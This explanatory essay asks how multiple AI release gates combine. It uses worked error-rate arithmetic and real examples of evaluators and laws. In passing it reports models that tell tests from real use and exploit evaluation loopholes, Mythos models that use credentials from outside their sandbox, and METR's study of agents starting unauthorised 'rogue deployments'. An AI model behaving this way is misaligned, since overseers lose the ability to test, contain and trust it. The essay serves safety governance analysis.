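# Does the weakest safety check decide whether a risky AI system is released?

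## What a safety gate is and which ones an AI system meets before release

Before a company releases a new AI system, its own staff test it for danger. Outside specialists may run more tests, and a government institute may get early access. The company must also meet the legal requirements of the places where it does business. An examination is a safety gate if its result can stop or permit the release. Other industries have long had such gates. A new medicine needs a regulator's approval, and a new aircraft design needs a certificate.

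Whether a system that has passed four gates is safer than a system that has passed one depends on how the gates are combined. In some arrangements, a dangerous system must get past every gate to be released, while in others it only has to get past the most lenient one.

Every gate has an input, a test and an output. The input is a system and evidence about it, such as test results, the developer's account of the training, or records of how people used earlier versions. The test compares this evidence with a standard, for instance that the system must not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The output is an approval, a rejection, or an approval with conditions.

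Approval often comes with conditions. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When approval is conditional, the assessment has to cover the restricted system that the public will use, so the approval is sound only if the restrictions work.

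### Two errors, and two ways of being weak

A gate makes a false approval when it passes a system too dangerous to release, and a false rejection when it stops one that is safe enough to release. Its false-approval rate is the share of dangerous systems it passes, and its false-rejection rate is the share of safe systems it stops. For a given danger, the weakest gate is the one with the highest false-approval rate, and the strictest is the one with the lowest.

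Both definitions need a standard independent of the gate's own rules. Suppose a reviewer's rules allow a model to double a novice's chance of producing a pathogen, and a model that does exactly this comes up for review. The reviewer measures the effect correctly, follows the rules and approves the model. The approval is still false if the model should not have been released.

That reviewer has a low standard and accepts the risk knowingly. A different reviewer might forbid any increase and still approve the same model, because the tests were too short or too easy, or because the model behaved differently while being tested. In that case the test is poor, and the risk gets through without anyone accepting it. The two gates need different repairs, because better measurement won't help the first, whose reviewer has already decided to tolerate the risk. The second does need better measurement,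 since a stricter rule does little when the reviewer cannot see the danger. Poor tests have recently become a more pressing worry. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Three invented gates, A, B and C, make the difference easier to see. All the numbers are made up.

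| Gate | False-approval rate, for a dangerous system | False-rejection rate, for a safe system |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Gate A is the weakest and approves a dangerous system half the time. Gate C is the strictest, but it also rejects one safe system in five. The share of approved systems that are dangerous depends both on these rates and on how many of the submitted systems are dangerous. If 100 systems out of 1,000 are dangerous, A approves 50 of them and 855 of the 900 safe ones, so about 5.5% of the systems it approves are dangerous. C approves 10 dangerous systems and 720 safe ones, which lowers the share to 1.4%, but it rejects 180 safe systems, compared with 45 for A.

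How much of A's weakness comes from its standard, and how much from its test? A simple model from signal detection theory gives an answer. Suppose each gate boils its evidence down to a single danger score and rejects every system above some cut-off. Suppose also that the scores of safe systems and of dangerous systems form two bell curves of equal width. The distance *d* between the two peaks then measures the quality of the test, and the position of the cut-off is the standard. In units of one standard deviation,

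*d* = *z*(1 − false-approval rate) + *z*(1 − false-rejection rate),

where *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For B the sum is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. For C the same two terms appear in the opposite order, so *d* is again 2.1. B and C have equally good tests, and C simply sets its cut-off lower. For A the sum is 0 + 1.64. A has a poorer test with a lenient cut-off on top of it.

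If A tightened its standard until it rejected one safe system in ten, as B does, it would still approve about 36% of dangerous systems, compared with 20% for B. A would need a better test to close the rest of the gap.

Figures like these would be hard to get for a real gate. Counting false approvals requires a fair number of systems that people agree are dangerous, but frontier models, the most capable of their time, come out a few at a time. Outsiders can instead observe who runs each gate, how they test, and what happens after a bad result.

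### One model on its way to release

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

The model's first gate was Anthropic's own. Like other large developers, Anthropic has a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and note that most risk management of this kind remains voluntary.

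Anthropic's framework requires stronger precautions once a model's abilities pass a certain threshold. To see how close the model was to the next biology threshold, expert teams used it to work through research scenarios, and graders scored their reports. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. This is an objection to the standard, since more measurement cannot make up for the lack of a cutoff set in advance.

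Another threshold concerns how much a model speeds up AI research, and thezvi thought Anthropic had decided wrongly on it. Days earlier, the evaluation nonprofit METR had estimated that AI was speeding up this research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. That estimate was for a somewhat stronger internal model, so it does not settle the matter for the released one, but it does show how much the framework leaves to Anthropic's judgement.

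Anthropic also measured how readily the model breaks out of confinement. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and that in most of them the model could succeed only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Some of this drop may be due to the test itself, because both new versions were more likely than any other recent Claude model to say they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

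Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low and released the model with conditions. Fable has filters that block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research tasks, and an older Claude model answers those requests instead. The developer decides whether to release a model, and in practice its executives make that decision.

Help Net Security lists METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as outside evaluators that tested the model before that decision. Such evaluators may have knowledge that the developer lacks, but the developer sets the terms of their work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a case from a different company. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model. It got four and reduced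 the scope of its work. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Having only four days makes the test weaker, however strict SecureBio's own standard may be.

AISI describes itself as a research organisation within a government ministry. When it was new, techUK (2024), a trade association, said that the institute was not a regulator and did not intend its evaluations to label a system safe or unsafe. Developers give it early access under voluntary agreements, and that access can lapse. Anthropic did not give it the previous model, Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a report that the White House had asked the two companies to withhold their newest models from the British until US officials had tested them. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models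 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the US government had changed course by October, and in November AISI was among the testers of the 5.2 model. Within a few months, this gate was missing for one model and present for its successor, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the institute's testing. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that a British minister has since declined to rule out making such tests a legal duty.

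AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a well-defended practice network with their cyber safeguards switched off. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the public gets a model with safeguards on. Whether that system is safe to release depends on how well the safeguards hold, which is a separate question.

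The American counterpart is a small centre in the Commerce Department, housed at the standards agency NIST. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name is the title of the NIST page that describes its tasks, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for dangers it can demonstrate, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. An executive order of June 2026 kept federal access to new models voluntary.

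In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described a centre that had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre is not on Help Net Security's list of those who tested the 5.2 model, but since it no longer publishes its research, its absence is only weak evidence that it did no testing.

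None of the outside examinations described so far binds the developer. The law does, but it mostly requires developers to examine themselves. The broadest duties come from the EU's AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. It identifies them mainly by the computation used in training, with a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists four duties for developers: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. Developers may do the evaluation themselves. A Code of Practice spells out the details, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one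 already considered safe or no adequate expert is available.

In the United States, the binding duties come from the states. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report incidents. Both leave outside audits optional, after legislators removed a mandatory outside evaluation from earlier versions. Illinois went further with S.B. 315, which CSIS lists as approved and as requiring outside evaluation. NPR reported some months later that no law requires it. CSIS is the better guide to what Illinois legislators approved because it compared the texts provision by provision, but the approved duty may not yet change what developers do.

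China also has binding rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reported in 2024 that governments other than China and the EU had mostly avoided binding regulation of advanced AI. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for public services that can influence opinion. These requirements are closer to an official gate than anything in the European or American rules, but they apply only to models offered to the Chinese public.

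Elsewhere, few rules are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. Only 22% of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample requires developers to evaluate their models. Many of these governments have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of those bodies has the power to act on the results.

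Only some of these examinations meet the definition of a gate. Anthropic's own review could certainly have stopped the 5.2 model. METR, Frontier Design and AISI supplied evidence, but Anthropic decided whether their findings would stop the release. The European and Californian rules require a developer to conduct a review and answer for it, but not to wait for an official's approval before release.

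### The chain and the Swiss cheese

People who argue about layered safety checks tend to picture them in one of two ways. The first is as a chain under load, which breaks at its weakest link however strong the others are. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks how well four frontier models resist misuse and uses a version of this picture in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". The reasoning is sound for that case, because someone who wants help with an attack can try all four models and needs only one of them to comply.

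The second picture comes from James Reason of the University of Manchester, who set out the underlying theory of accidents in 1990. Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another. Every slice has holes that change in size and position over time. Some holes come from mistakes made on the spot, such as a tester misreading a result. Others lie dormant for months, such as when nobody has updated a set of test questions since the last generation of models. If a hazard passes through a hole in one slice, the next slice stops it, unless holes in all the slices line up for a moment and the hazard gets through to cause an accident.

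Engineers call the practice behind this picture defence in depth. It puts several imperfect protections in a row so that none of them is a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure alone lets the danger through. Critics of Reason's model say people apply it too widely. That complaint has some force for release decisions, because a row of reviewers looks like a row of slices regardless of the reviewers' powers.

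The Swiss cheese image fits an all-must-approve chain, where one rejection stops the release. A dangerous system has to get past A, B and C, so A's coin-toss performance matters less than it seems, because C can still reject what A approves. The weakest-link image fits a one-is-enough arrangement, where a single approval permits the release. A developer whom B and C have turned away can still go to A, so C's strictness provides no protection.

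When every gate must approve a release, any one gate can stop a dangerous system, so the weakest gate does not decide the outcome. Calling this arrangement a "chain" can mislead, because a chain fails at its weakest link. A safe system, however, is kept off the market by a single false rejection from any gate.

Fable 5.2's release process fits neither picture well. Several parties examined it, which resembles Reason's Swiss cheese model, but each layer in that model must be able to stop a failure. Findings from METR or AISI can help Anthropic close gaps in its own review. They add another layer only if the developer has committed, or is legally required, to hold the release when the findings are bad.

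## When every gate must approve: how the errors combine

Suppose a law required developers to hold a release after a bad finding, and required approval from all three of the invented gates in the table above, A, B and C. How often would a dangerous system still reach the public?

Take 100 dangerous systems. Gate A approves 50 of them. If B does as well on those 50 as on dangerous systems in general, it approves a fifth of them, which leaves 10, and C then approves one of the 10. The false-approval rate of the whole chain is the product of the three gates' rates:

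0.50 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.01.

A fourth gate would add a fourth factor. No factor is larger than 1, so an extra gate cannot raise the product, however bad the gate is.

The multiplication assumes that the errors are independent, meaning that A's approval of a dangerous system makes B's approval of it neither more nor less likely. If the gates share errors, the rate at which they all approve a dangerous system is higher than the product. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) proves this for a standard model of correlated votes.

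The chain can release at most 10% of dangerous systems, though, because every release needs C's approval and C approves only 10% of dangerous systems.

The same argument works for any number of gates and any pattern of errors. A chain in which every gate must approve is always at least as strict as its strictest gate. The chain's miss rate would reach its maximum of 0.10 only if the 10 dangerous systems that C misses were all among the 20 that B misses and the 50 that A misses. The rate would be 0 if no dangerous system got past all three gates. The individual rates therefore place the chain's rate between 0 and 0.10, and narrowing it to 0.01 requires assuming that the gates' errors are independent. Even in the worst case, the chain's rate is below A's rate of 0.50.

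### What each gate contributes

If the errors are independent, removing A, the weakest gate, raises the chain's false-approval rate from 0.01 to 0.02. Removing B raises it to 0.05, and removing C, the strictest, raises it to 0.10. In the worst case, B misses everything C misses and A misses everything B misses, so the rate is 0.10 with or without A and B.

Unlike removing a gate, halving a gate's rate has the same effect whichever gate it is. Because the rates multiply, the chain's rate also halves, to 0.005, whether A goes from 0.50 to 0.25 or C goes from 0.10 to 0.05. For a cut of a given number of percentage points, the strictest gate is the better target. Taking five points off C's rate halves the chain's rate, whereas taking five points off A's only lowers it from 0.010 to 0.009.

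The weakest gate is therefore the best place to spend money only if its miss rate costs the least to halve. That may well be true, because a gate that misses half of all dangerous systems may be missing many for simple reasons, such as an evaluator having four days for work that often needs twenty. A gate that already catches 90% probably has few easy improvements left. But somebody has to check in each case what the improvements would actually cost.

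The ceiling gives a reason to favour the strictest gate. Someone who wants a guarantee that doesn't assume independence can lower the ceiling only by improving C or by making another gate stricter than C is now.

### The price in safe systems

A safe system has to get past all three gates too. If the errors are again independent, it does so with probability

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684.

The chain stops about 32% of safe systems, although no single gate rejects more than 20%. If the gates' errors are not independent, the figure could be anywhere from 20%, C's own false-rejection rate, to 35%, the sum of the three rates. Adding more independent gates raises the share of safe systems stopped. Ten independent gates like B would let through 35% of safe systems, and twenty would let through 12%.

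The gates differ in how many safe systems they stop for each dangerous one. If 100 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous, adding A to a chain of B and C stops one more dangerous system and 32 more safe ones. Adding B to A and C stops four more dangerous systems and 68 more safe ones, and adding C to A and B stops nine more dangerous systems and 154 more safe ones. The ratio is about 17 safe systems per dangerous one for both B and C, and 32 for A. A has the worst ratio even though it rejects the fewest safe systems, because it stops so few dangerous systems that the other gates would have let through.

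A is worth keeping if one dangerous release does more harm than wrongly stopping 32 safe systems. That is easy to believe for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not for one whose worst fault is bad tax advice. The harm from a false rejection also varies. A developer that can add a safeguard and resubmit a month later loses much less than one that has to abandon the model.

The calculation changes when a gate halves its false-approval rate by tightening its standard rather than improving its test. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the gate's false-rejection rate then rises from 5% to 17% for A, from 10% to 20% for B, and from 20% to 32% for C. The share of safe systems that clear the whole chain falls from 68% to 60% if A alone is tightened, 61% if B alone is, and 58% if C alone is. Tightening B therefore rejects the fewest additional safe systems, by a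 small margin, and B is neither the weakest gate nor the strictest.

### How many released systems are dangerous

The public never meets the systems that the chain stops. What matters to a user is the share of *released* systems that are dangerous.

If 10% of the 1,000 candidates are dangerous, as before, the chain releases 100 × 0.01 = 1 of the dangerous systems and 900 × 0.684 = 615.6 of the safe ones, so the dangerous share is

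1 / (1 + 615.6) = 0.0016, or about 0.16%.

With C as the only gate, the share was 1.4%.

Odds give the same answer and show each gate's contribution more clearly. A approves 95% of safe systems and 50% of dangerous ones, so its approval is 1.9 times as likely for a safe system as for a dangerous one. The ratio is 4.5 for B and 8 for C. Because the gates provide independent evidence, the ratios can be multiplied, and 1.9 × 4.5 × 8 = 68.4. Three approvals therefore raise the odds that a candidate is safe from 9:1 before review to about 616:1.

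If the share of dangerous candidates rises to half, 1.4% of the systems that the same chain releases are dangerous, about nine times the previous percentage.

Adding gates cannot increase the number of dangerous releases, but shared errors can also cause it to increase the dangerous share of releases. Suppose the chain releases 10 dangerous systems, its ceiling, instead of one, while still approving 68.4% of the safe ones. The dangerous share is then 1.6%, slightly worse than the 1.4% for C alone, because A and B stop no dangerous system that C would have released but do reject some safe ones.

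### Hierarchies and polyarchies

In the 1980s the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out how a group's decisions depend on the way its fallible members are arranged. They considered investment projects, where the people choosing cannot always tell which projects will make money and which will lose money. Sah and Stiglitz compared a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, in which any one unit can approve it. They loosely associated hierarchies with bureaucracies and polyarchies with markets, where a second firm may take up an idea that the first has turned down.

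Sah and Stiglitz's *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) covers the simplest case, with two identical reviewers who each approve a project of a given kind with probability *p*. In a hierarchy both must approve, so the probability of approval is *p*². In a polyarchy the second reviewer sees whatever the first one rejects, so the probability is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, *p*² is smaller, so a hierarchy approves fewer projects, both good and bad. With two copies of gate B, a hierarchy has a false-approval rate of 0.04 and a false-rejection rate of 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.01 for a polyarchy.

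Which is better? Sah and Stiglitz point out that the two arrangements treat a project differently only when the reviewers disagree. If both approve, it goes ahead either way, and if both reject, it stops either way. A hierarchy rejects the split cases and a polyarchy accepts them, so the choice depends on whether the split cases are worth accepting on average. Let *a* be each reviewer's false-approval rate, *r* the false-rejection rate, *q* the share of candidates that are dangerous, *L* the harm from a false approval and *G* the benefit lost through a false rejection. In these terms, their condition for preferring the hierarchy is

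*q* × *L* × *a*(1 − *a*) > (1 − *q*) × *G* × *r*(1 − *r*).

Two copies of B would disagree on 32 of the 100 dangerous systems and 162 of the 900 safe ones. Rejecting these systems is right if a false approval does more than 162/32 (about five) times as much harm as a false rejection. If *qL* equals (1 − *q*)*G*, the harms cancel out, and the hierarchy is better exactly when a reviewer is more likely to approve a dangerous system than to reject a safe one.

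Sah and Stiglitz call rejecting a good project a Type I error and approving a bad one a Type II error. Li and Hai, who build on the same model, reverse the labels, which can cause confusion when comparing this literature with later work.

The model assumes that reviewers are equally able, judge independently, and pass on only a yes or a no. The last assumption is strong, because a reviewer who could share everything they had learned would allow a better final decision than any rule for counting approvals. Real evaluators of AI systems write reports that reviewers at later gates can read. These reports make decisions better informed, but may make the reviewers' judgments less independent.

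Sah and Stiglitz also assume that everyone wants the same outcome and that people differ only in what they see. A developer with a product to sell and a government institute worried about weapons do not obviously fit that description. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) drop this assumption in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*. They turn each member's preferences into a probability of approving, combine the probabilities under a given rule, and then find the single set of preferences that would have produced the group's behaviour. Those preferences value each option at close to the lowest value any member gives it when approval must be unanimous, and close to the highest when one approval is enough. A chain in which every gate must approve therefore behaves roughly like the member most reluctant about the case at hand, who may differ from case to case.

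#### Running costs and the pool of candidates

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, add the cost of reviewing. A committee that must be unanimous makes the same decisions as a hierarchy, but every member examines every project, while later levels of a hierarchy see only what earlier levels have passed. For the three invented gates and a pool that is 10% dangerous, a committee needs three reviews per candidate. A sequence in the order A, B, C needs 2.7 on average, and the reverse order needs 2.4. If the gates' rates are fixed, the order doesn't affect which systems get through, so when all reviews cost the same it makes sense to put the strictest gate first.

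The saving comes with more delay, and Sah and Stiglitz note that a hierarchy has the longest delays of the arrangements they compare. If each evaluation takes 20 business days, three evaluations take twelve weeks in sequence and four weeks in parallel. A developer racing competitors will probably care more about the extra eight weeks than about the reviewers' fees.

The arrangement of reviewers also affects which systems developers build. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in the first version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, model inventors who choose which kinds of projects to produce and gain more when a project is approved. Two copies of B in a hierarchy approve 81% of safe systems and 4% of dangerous ones, so making a system safe multiplies its chance of release by about 20. In a polyarchy the figures are 99% and 36%, a ratio of less than three. A developer that earns nothing from a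 rejected system therefore has more reason to build a safe one if both reviewers must approve. The polyarchy can give the stronger incentive when reviewers reject a great deal and inventors also gain enough from rejected projects. For gates like B, the model suggests that a hierarchy should improve the pool of candidates as well as filter it, and the 0.16% figure doesn't include that benefit.

### Requiring some of the approvals

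Between the hierarchy and the polyarchy lie rules that require *k* approvals out of *n*. If all *n* reviewers are alike and independent, and each approves with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* approvals is

Σ *C*(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*.

Here *C*(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* reviewers approve. Setting *k* = *n* gives the all-must-approve chain, and *k* = 1 gives the one-is-enough arrangement. A, B and C are not alike, so for them one has to add up the possible combinations separately. The results, with the last two columns again for 1,000 candidates of which 100 are dangerous, are:

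| Approvals required | False-approval rate | False-rejection rate | Dangerous systems released | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.64 | 0.001 | 64 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01 | 0.316 | 1 | 284 |

Requiring two approvals instead of one prevents 49 dangerous releases and stops 29 more safe systems, which is worthwhile if a dangerous release is at least as bad as wrongly stopping a safe system. Requiring all three approvals prevents another 14 dangerous releases but stops roughly 250 more safe systems, or about 18 for each dangerous release prevented. Unanimity is therefore the right rule here if a dangerous release is more than about 18 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe system. Below that ratio, requiring two out of three approvals is right.

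The averages don't show that the majority rule has a higher false-approval rate than C alone (0.15 versus 0.10). The rate is higher because A and B together can outvote C, and the ceiling from the start of this section applies only when no gate can be outvoted. The majority rule also counts every vote equally, which discards useful information when one reviewer is known to be much better than another.

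Sah and Stiglitz derive the general rule for identical reviewers. The best *k* depends on the reviewers' error rates and on a single number that combines the quality of the pool with the stakes:

(share dangerous × cost of a false approval) / (share safe × cost of a false rejection).

The larger this number, the more approvals the rule should require. If it equals 1 and the two error rates are equal, a simple majority is best. If it is above 1 and reviewers are more prone to false approvals than to false rejections, the rule should require more than a simple majority. As a committee grows, the best *k* grows too, but by less than one for each new member. In the invented example, unanimity becomes worthwhile when the number reaches about 2.

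Li and Hai use the same number and give deployment gates and safety reviews as cases where it is large. To test whether choosing *k* by cost helps in practice, they had 28 language models approve or reject items with known answers: factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, short programs, and answers that might repeat a popular misconception. They estimated each model's error rates on half of the items, picked the best *k* for various committees and cost ratios, and scored those choices on the other half. Choosing *k* by cost cut the average loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority, even when they treated errors as independent. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the loss further, but by less. Judging whether a short program is correct is very different from judging whether a frontier model is safe, but the experiment suggests that a majority is a poor default when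 one kind of error is worse than the other.

More reviewers can lower both error rates at once. Three independent copies of B that must all approve have a false-approval rate of 0.8% and stop 27% of safe systems. Five independent copies, at least four of which must approve, have a false-approval rate of 0.7% and stop only 8% of safe systems. In its review of this literature, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) credits Christensen and Knudsen (2010) with the general point that intermediate forms can achieve combinations of errors that pure hierarchies and polyarchies cannot, though they require consulting more people.

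Gates can also be nested. In one design that Sah and Stiglitz describe, several hierarchies work side by side, and approval from any one of them is enough. Two pairs of B gates arranged this way have a false-approval rate of 7.8% and a false-rejection rate of 3.6%, compared with 20% and 10% for a single B. By nesting such structures repeatedly, an organisation could in theory get as close to perfect screening as it liked, even with poor reviewers, as long as they did better than chance. Sah and Stiglitz say that cost prevents this.

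### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The shortage of independent reviewers is probably the tighter limit for frontier AI, because few organisations can test such models and many of them use similar methods. But independence alone is not enough for the product rule to hold.

All the rates must refer to the same danger. If B and C test only for hacking skills, they will approve nearly every system whose danger is biological, so their false-approval rates for that danger are close to 1 and the chain's rate is close to A's 0.50.

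Every gate must also have a real veto. Suppose the developer overrides half of C's rejections of dangerous systems. The share of dangerous systems that get past C rises from 0.10 to 0.55, and the share that get past the whole chain rises from 0.01 to 0.055. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in a later draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, observe that requiring every approval is equivalent to letting a project proceed unless someone vetoes it, provided there are no coordination costs. In practice, messages go missing and reviews run late. A review that never arrives holds up the release if approvals are required, but counts as consent if the release proceeds unless someone vetoes it.

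The developer must not be able to choose the reviewers or resubmit an unchanged system until it passes. Sah and Stiglitz rule out resubmission by assuming that no reviewer sees the same project twice.

Finally, each gate must be as strict inside the chain as it would be alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in the published version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, stress that an arrangement affects the errors people make as well as how those errors add up. In the 1985 draft, they let reviewers set their own cut-offs. Reviewers in a hierarchy choose looser cut-offs than reviewers in a polyarchy because they know someone else will check the same project. The hierarchy then may not reject more bad projects than the polyarchy.

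The ceiling still holds, but it applies to the rates the gates have once they are part of the chain. If A relaxed from 0.50 to 0.70, B from 0.20 to 0.50 and C from 0.10 to 0.30, the chain's false-approval rate would be 0.105 even if their errors were independent, which is slightly worse than C working alone at its original 0.10.

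## When each gate checks for a different danger

The chain's false-approval rate of 0.01 came from multiplying three rates for the same danger. In practice, evaluators of AI systems tend to specialise in different dangers, such as hacking, pathogens, or models that escape their developer's control. Suppose A, B and C divide the work in this way. Each keeps its old false-approval rate for the danger it tests for, and an empty cell means the gate does not test for that danger.

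| Gate | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of human control | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | | | |
| B | | 0.20 | | |
| C | | | 0.10 | |
| Whole chain | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

An empty cell counts as a pass rate of 1. A model that is dangerous because it can break into computer networks therefore passes all three gates with probability 0.50 × 1 × 1 = 0.50. Making B and C stricter doesn't lower this probability, because they test only for pathogens and runaway agents. At most one gate tests for any given danger. No gate tests for privacy, so a model that reveals personal data from its training material always passes.

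The ceiling set by the strictest gate still applies, but for cyberattack that gate is now A.

B and C may still stop some hacking models through false alarms about the dangers they check for. With their earlier false-rejection rates of 10% and 20%, that would lower a hacking model's chance of release from 0.50 to 0.36. This is poor protection because the false alarms stop harmless systems just as often, and a developer who resolves a false alarm can resubmit the model with its hacking skills intact.

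Dividing the work also changes which gate is most worth improving. If there are 400 dangerous systems, 100 for each column of the table, the chain releases 50 + 20 + 10 + 100 = 180 of them. It would release 4 if every gate tested for every danger at its usual miss rate and the errors were independent. It now matters which gate's miss rate is halved, because halving A's prevents 25 dangerous releases, B's 10, and C's 5. The weakest tester is therefore the best one to improve, unless a column is empty. The privacy column is empty here, and a new test that misses half of the systems with that danger would prevent 50 releases, as many as making A perfect.

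Some models are dangerous in more than one way, so more than one gate can stop them. A model that could help both hackers and makers of biological weapons gets past both A and B with probability 0.10 if the gates' errors are independent. But developers often repair a rejected model. If B rejects the model and the developer adds a filter for biology questions, only A can then stop the release of a model that could still help hackers.

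### What real evaluators examine

The American centre CAISI has a fairly narrow brief, focused on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce described this focus in the same words before the centre was renamed. The centre doesn't list loss of control among these dangers, though the wording doesn't rule it out. According to NIST, the centre also examines foreign systems for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour.

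Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, covers more areas. *Our Research Agenda* lists six: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve both medicine and weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. Privacy isn't one of them. According to its *About* page, the institute tests systems before and after launch.

METR focuses on whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines one form of this danger, that agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly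 robust against countermeasures. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when companies release models. This schedule suits a danger that begins before any release, but it means the exercise isn't a release gate.

Other evaluators have an even narrower focus. SecureBio tests models' biological abilities, and the security firm Irregular tests their hacking abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real computer systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

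European regulators check for different things. The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The assessment covers data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and similar requirements, but a general-purpose model does not need one before release. Data protection authorities check whether a company had a legal basis for using people's data and respects their rights over it, but they don't test whether a model can help hackers.

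The developers' own reviews are the broadest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour, child safety, self-harm and elections. It has no chapter on privacy, which a company's lawyers probably handle separately. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra deals mainly with hacking and misaligned behaviour, but also covers the protection of users under 18 and attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

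| Examiner | Cyberattack | Biological misuse | Loss of human control | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own review | yes | yes | yes | |
| CAISSI | yes | yes | | |
| AISI | yes | yes | yes | |
| METR | | | yes | |
| SecureBio | | yes | | |
| Irregular | yes | | | |
| European data protection authorities | | | | yes |

Most cells are empty, but the first three columns have more entries than in the invented example. But the table shows what each body is prepared to examine, and a particular model may be examined by only a few of them. The privacy column has a single entry, from authorities that enforce binding law. The research centre GovAI found that privacy law caused most of the delayed releases it studied.

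Other dangers would need their own columns. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They accept that an audit may be narrow if all the audits together cover everything. No institution seems to have the job of checking that they do. For self-harm or child safety, the developer's own review may be the only gate before release.

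A "yes" in the table can also stand for a very limited test. The AI Security Institute's research agenda describes tests of whether models comply with requests for help with crime. The tests so far use only text and single requests, so they would miss a model that refuses at first but complies after a longer conversation. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1, with its safeguards removed, could run an influence campaign. The score fell within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model had to persuade were simulated. In both cases someone has tested for the danger, but the false-approval rate could still be high.

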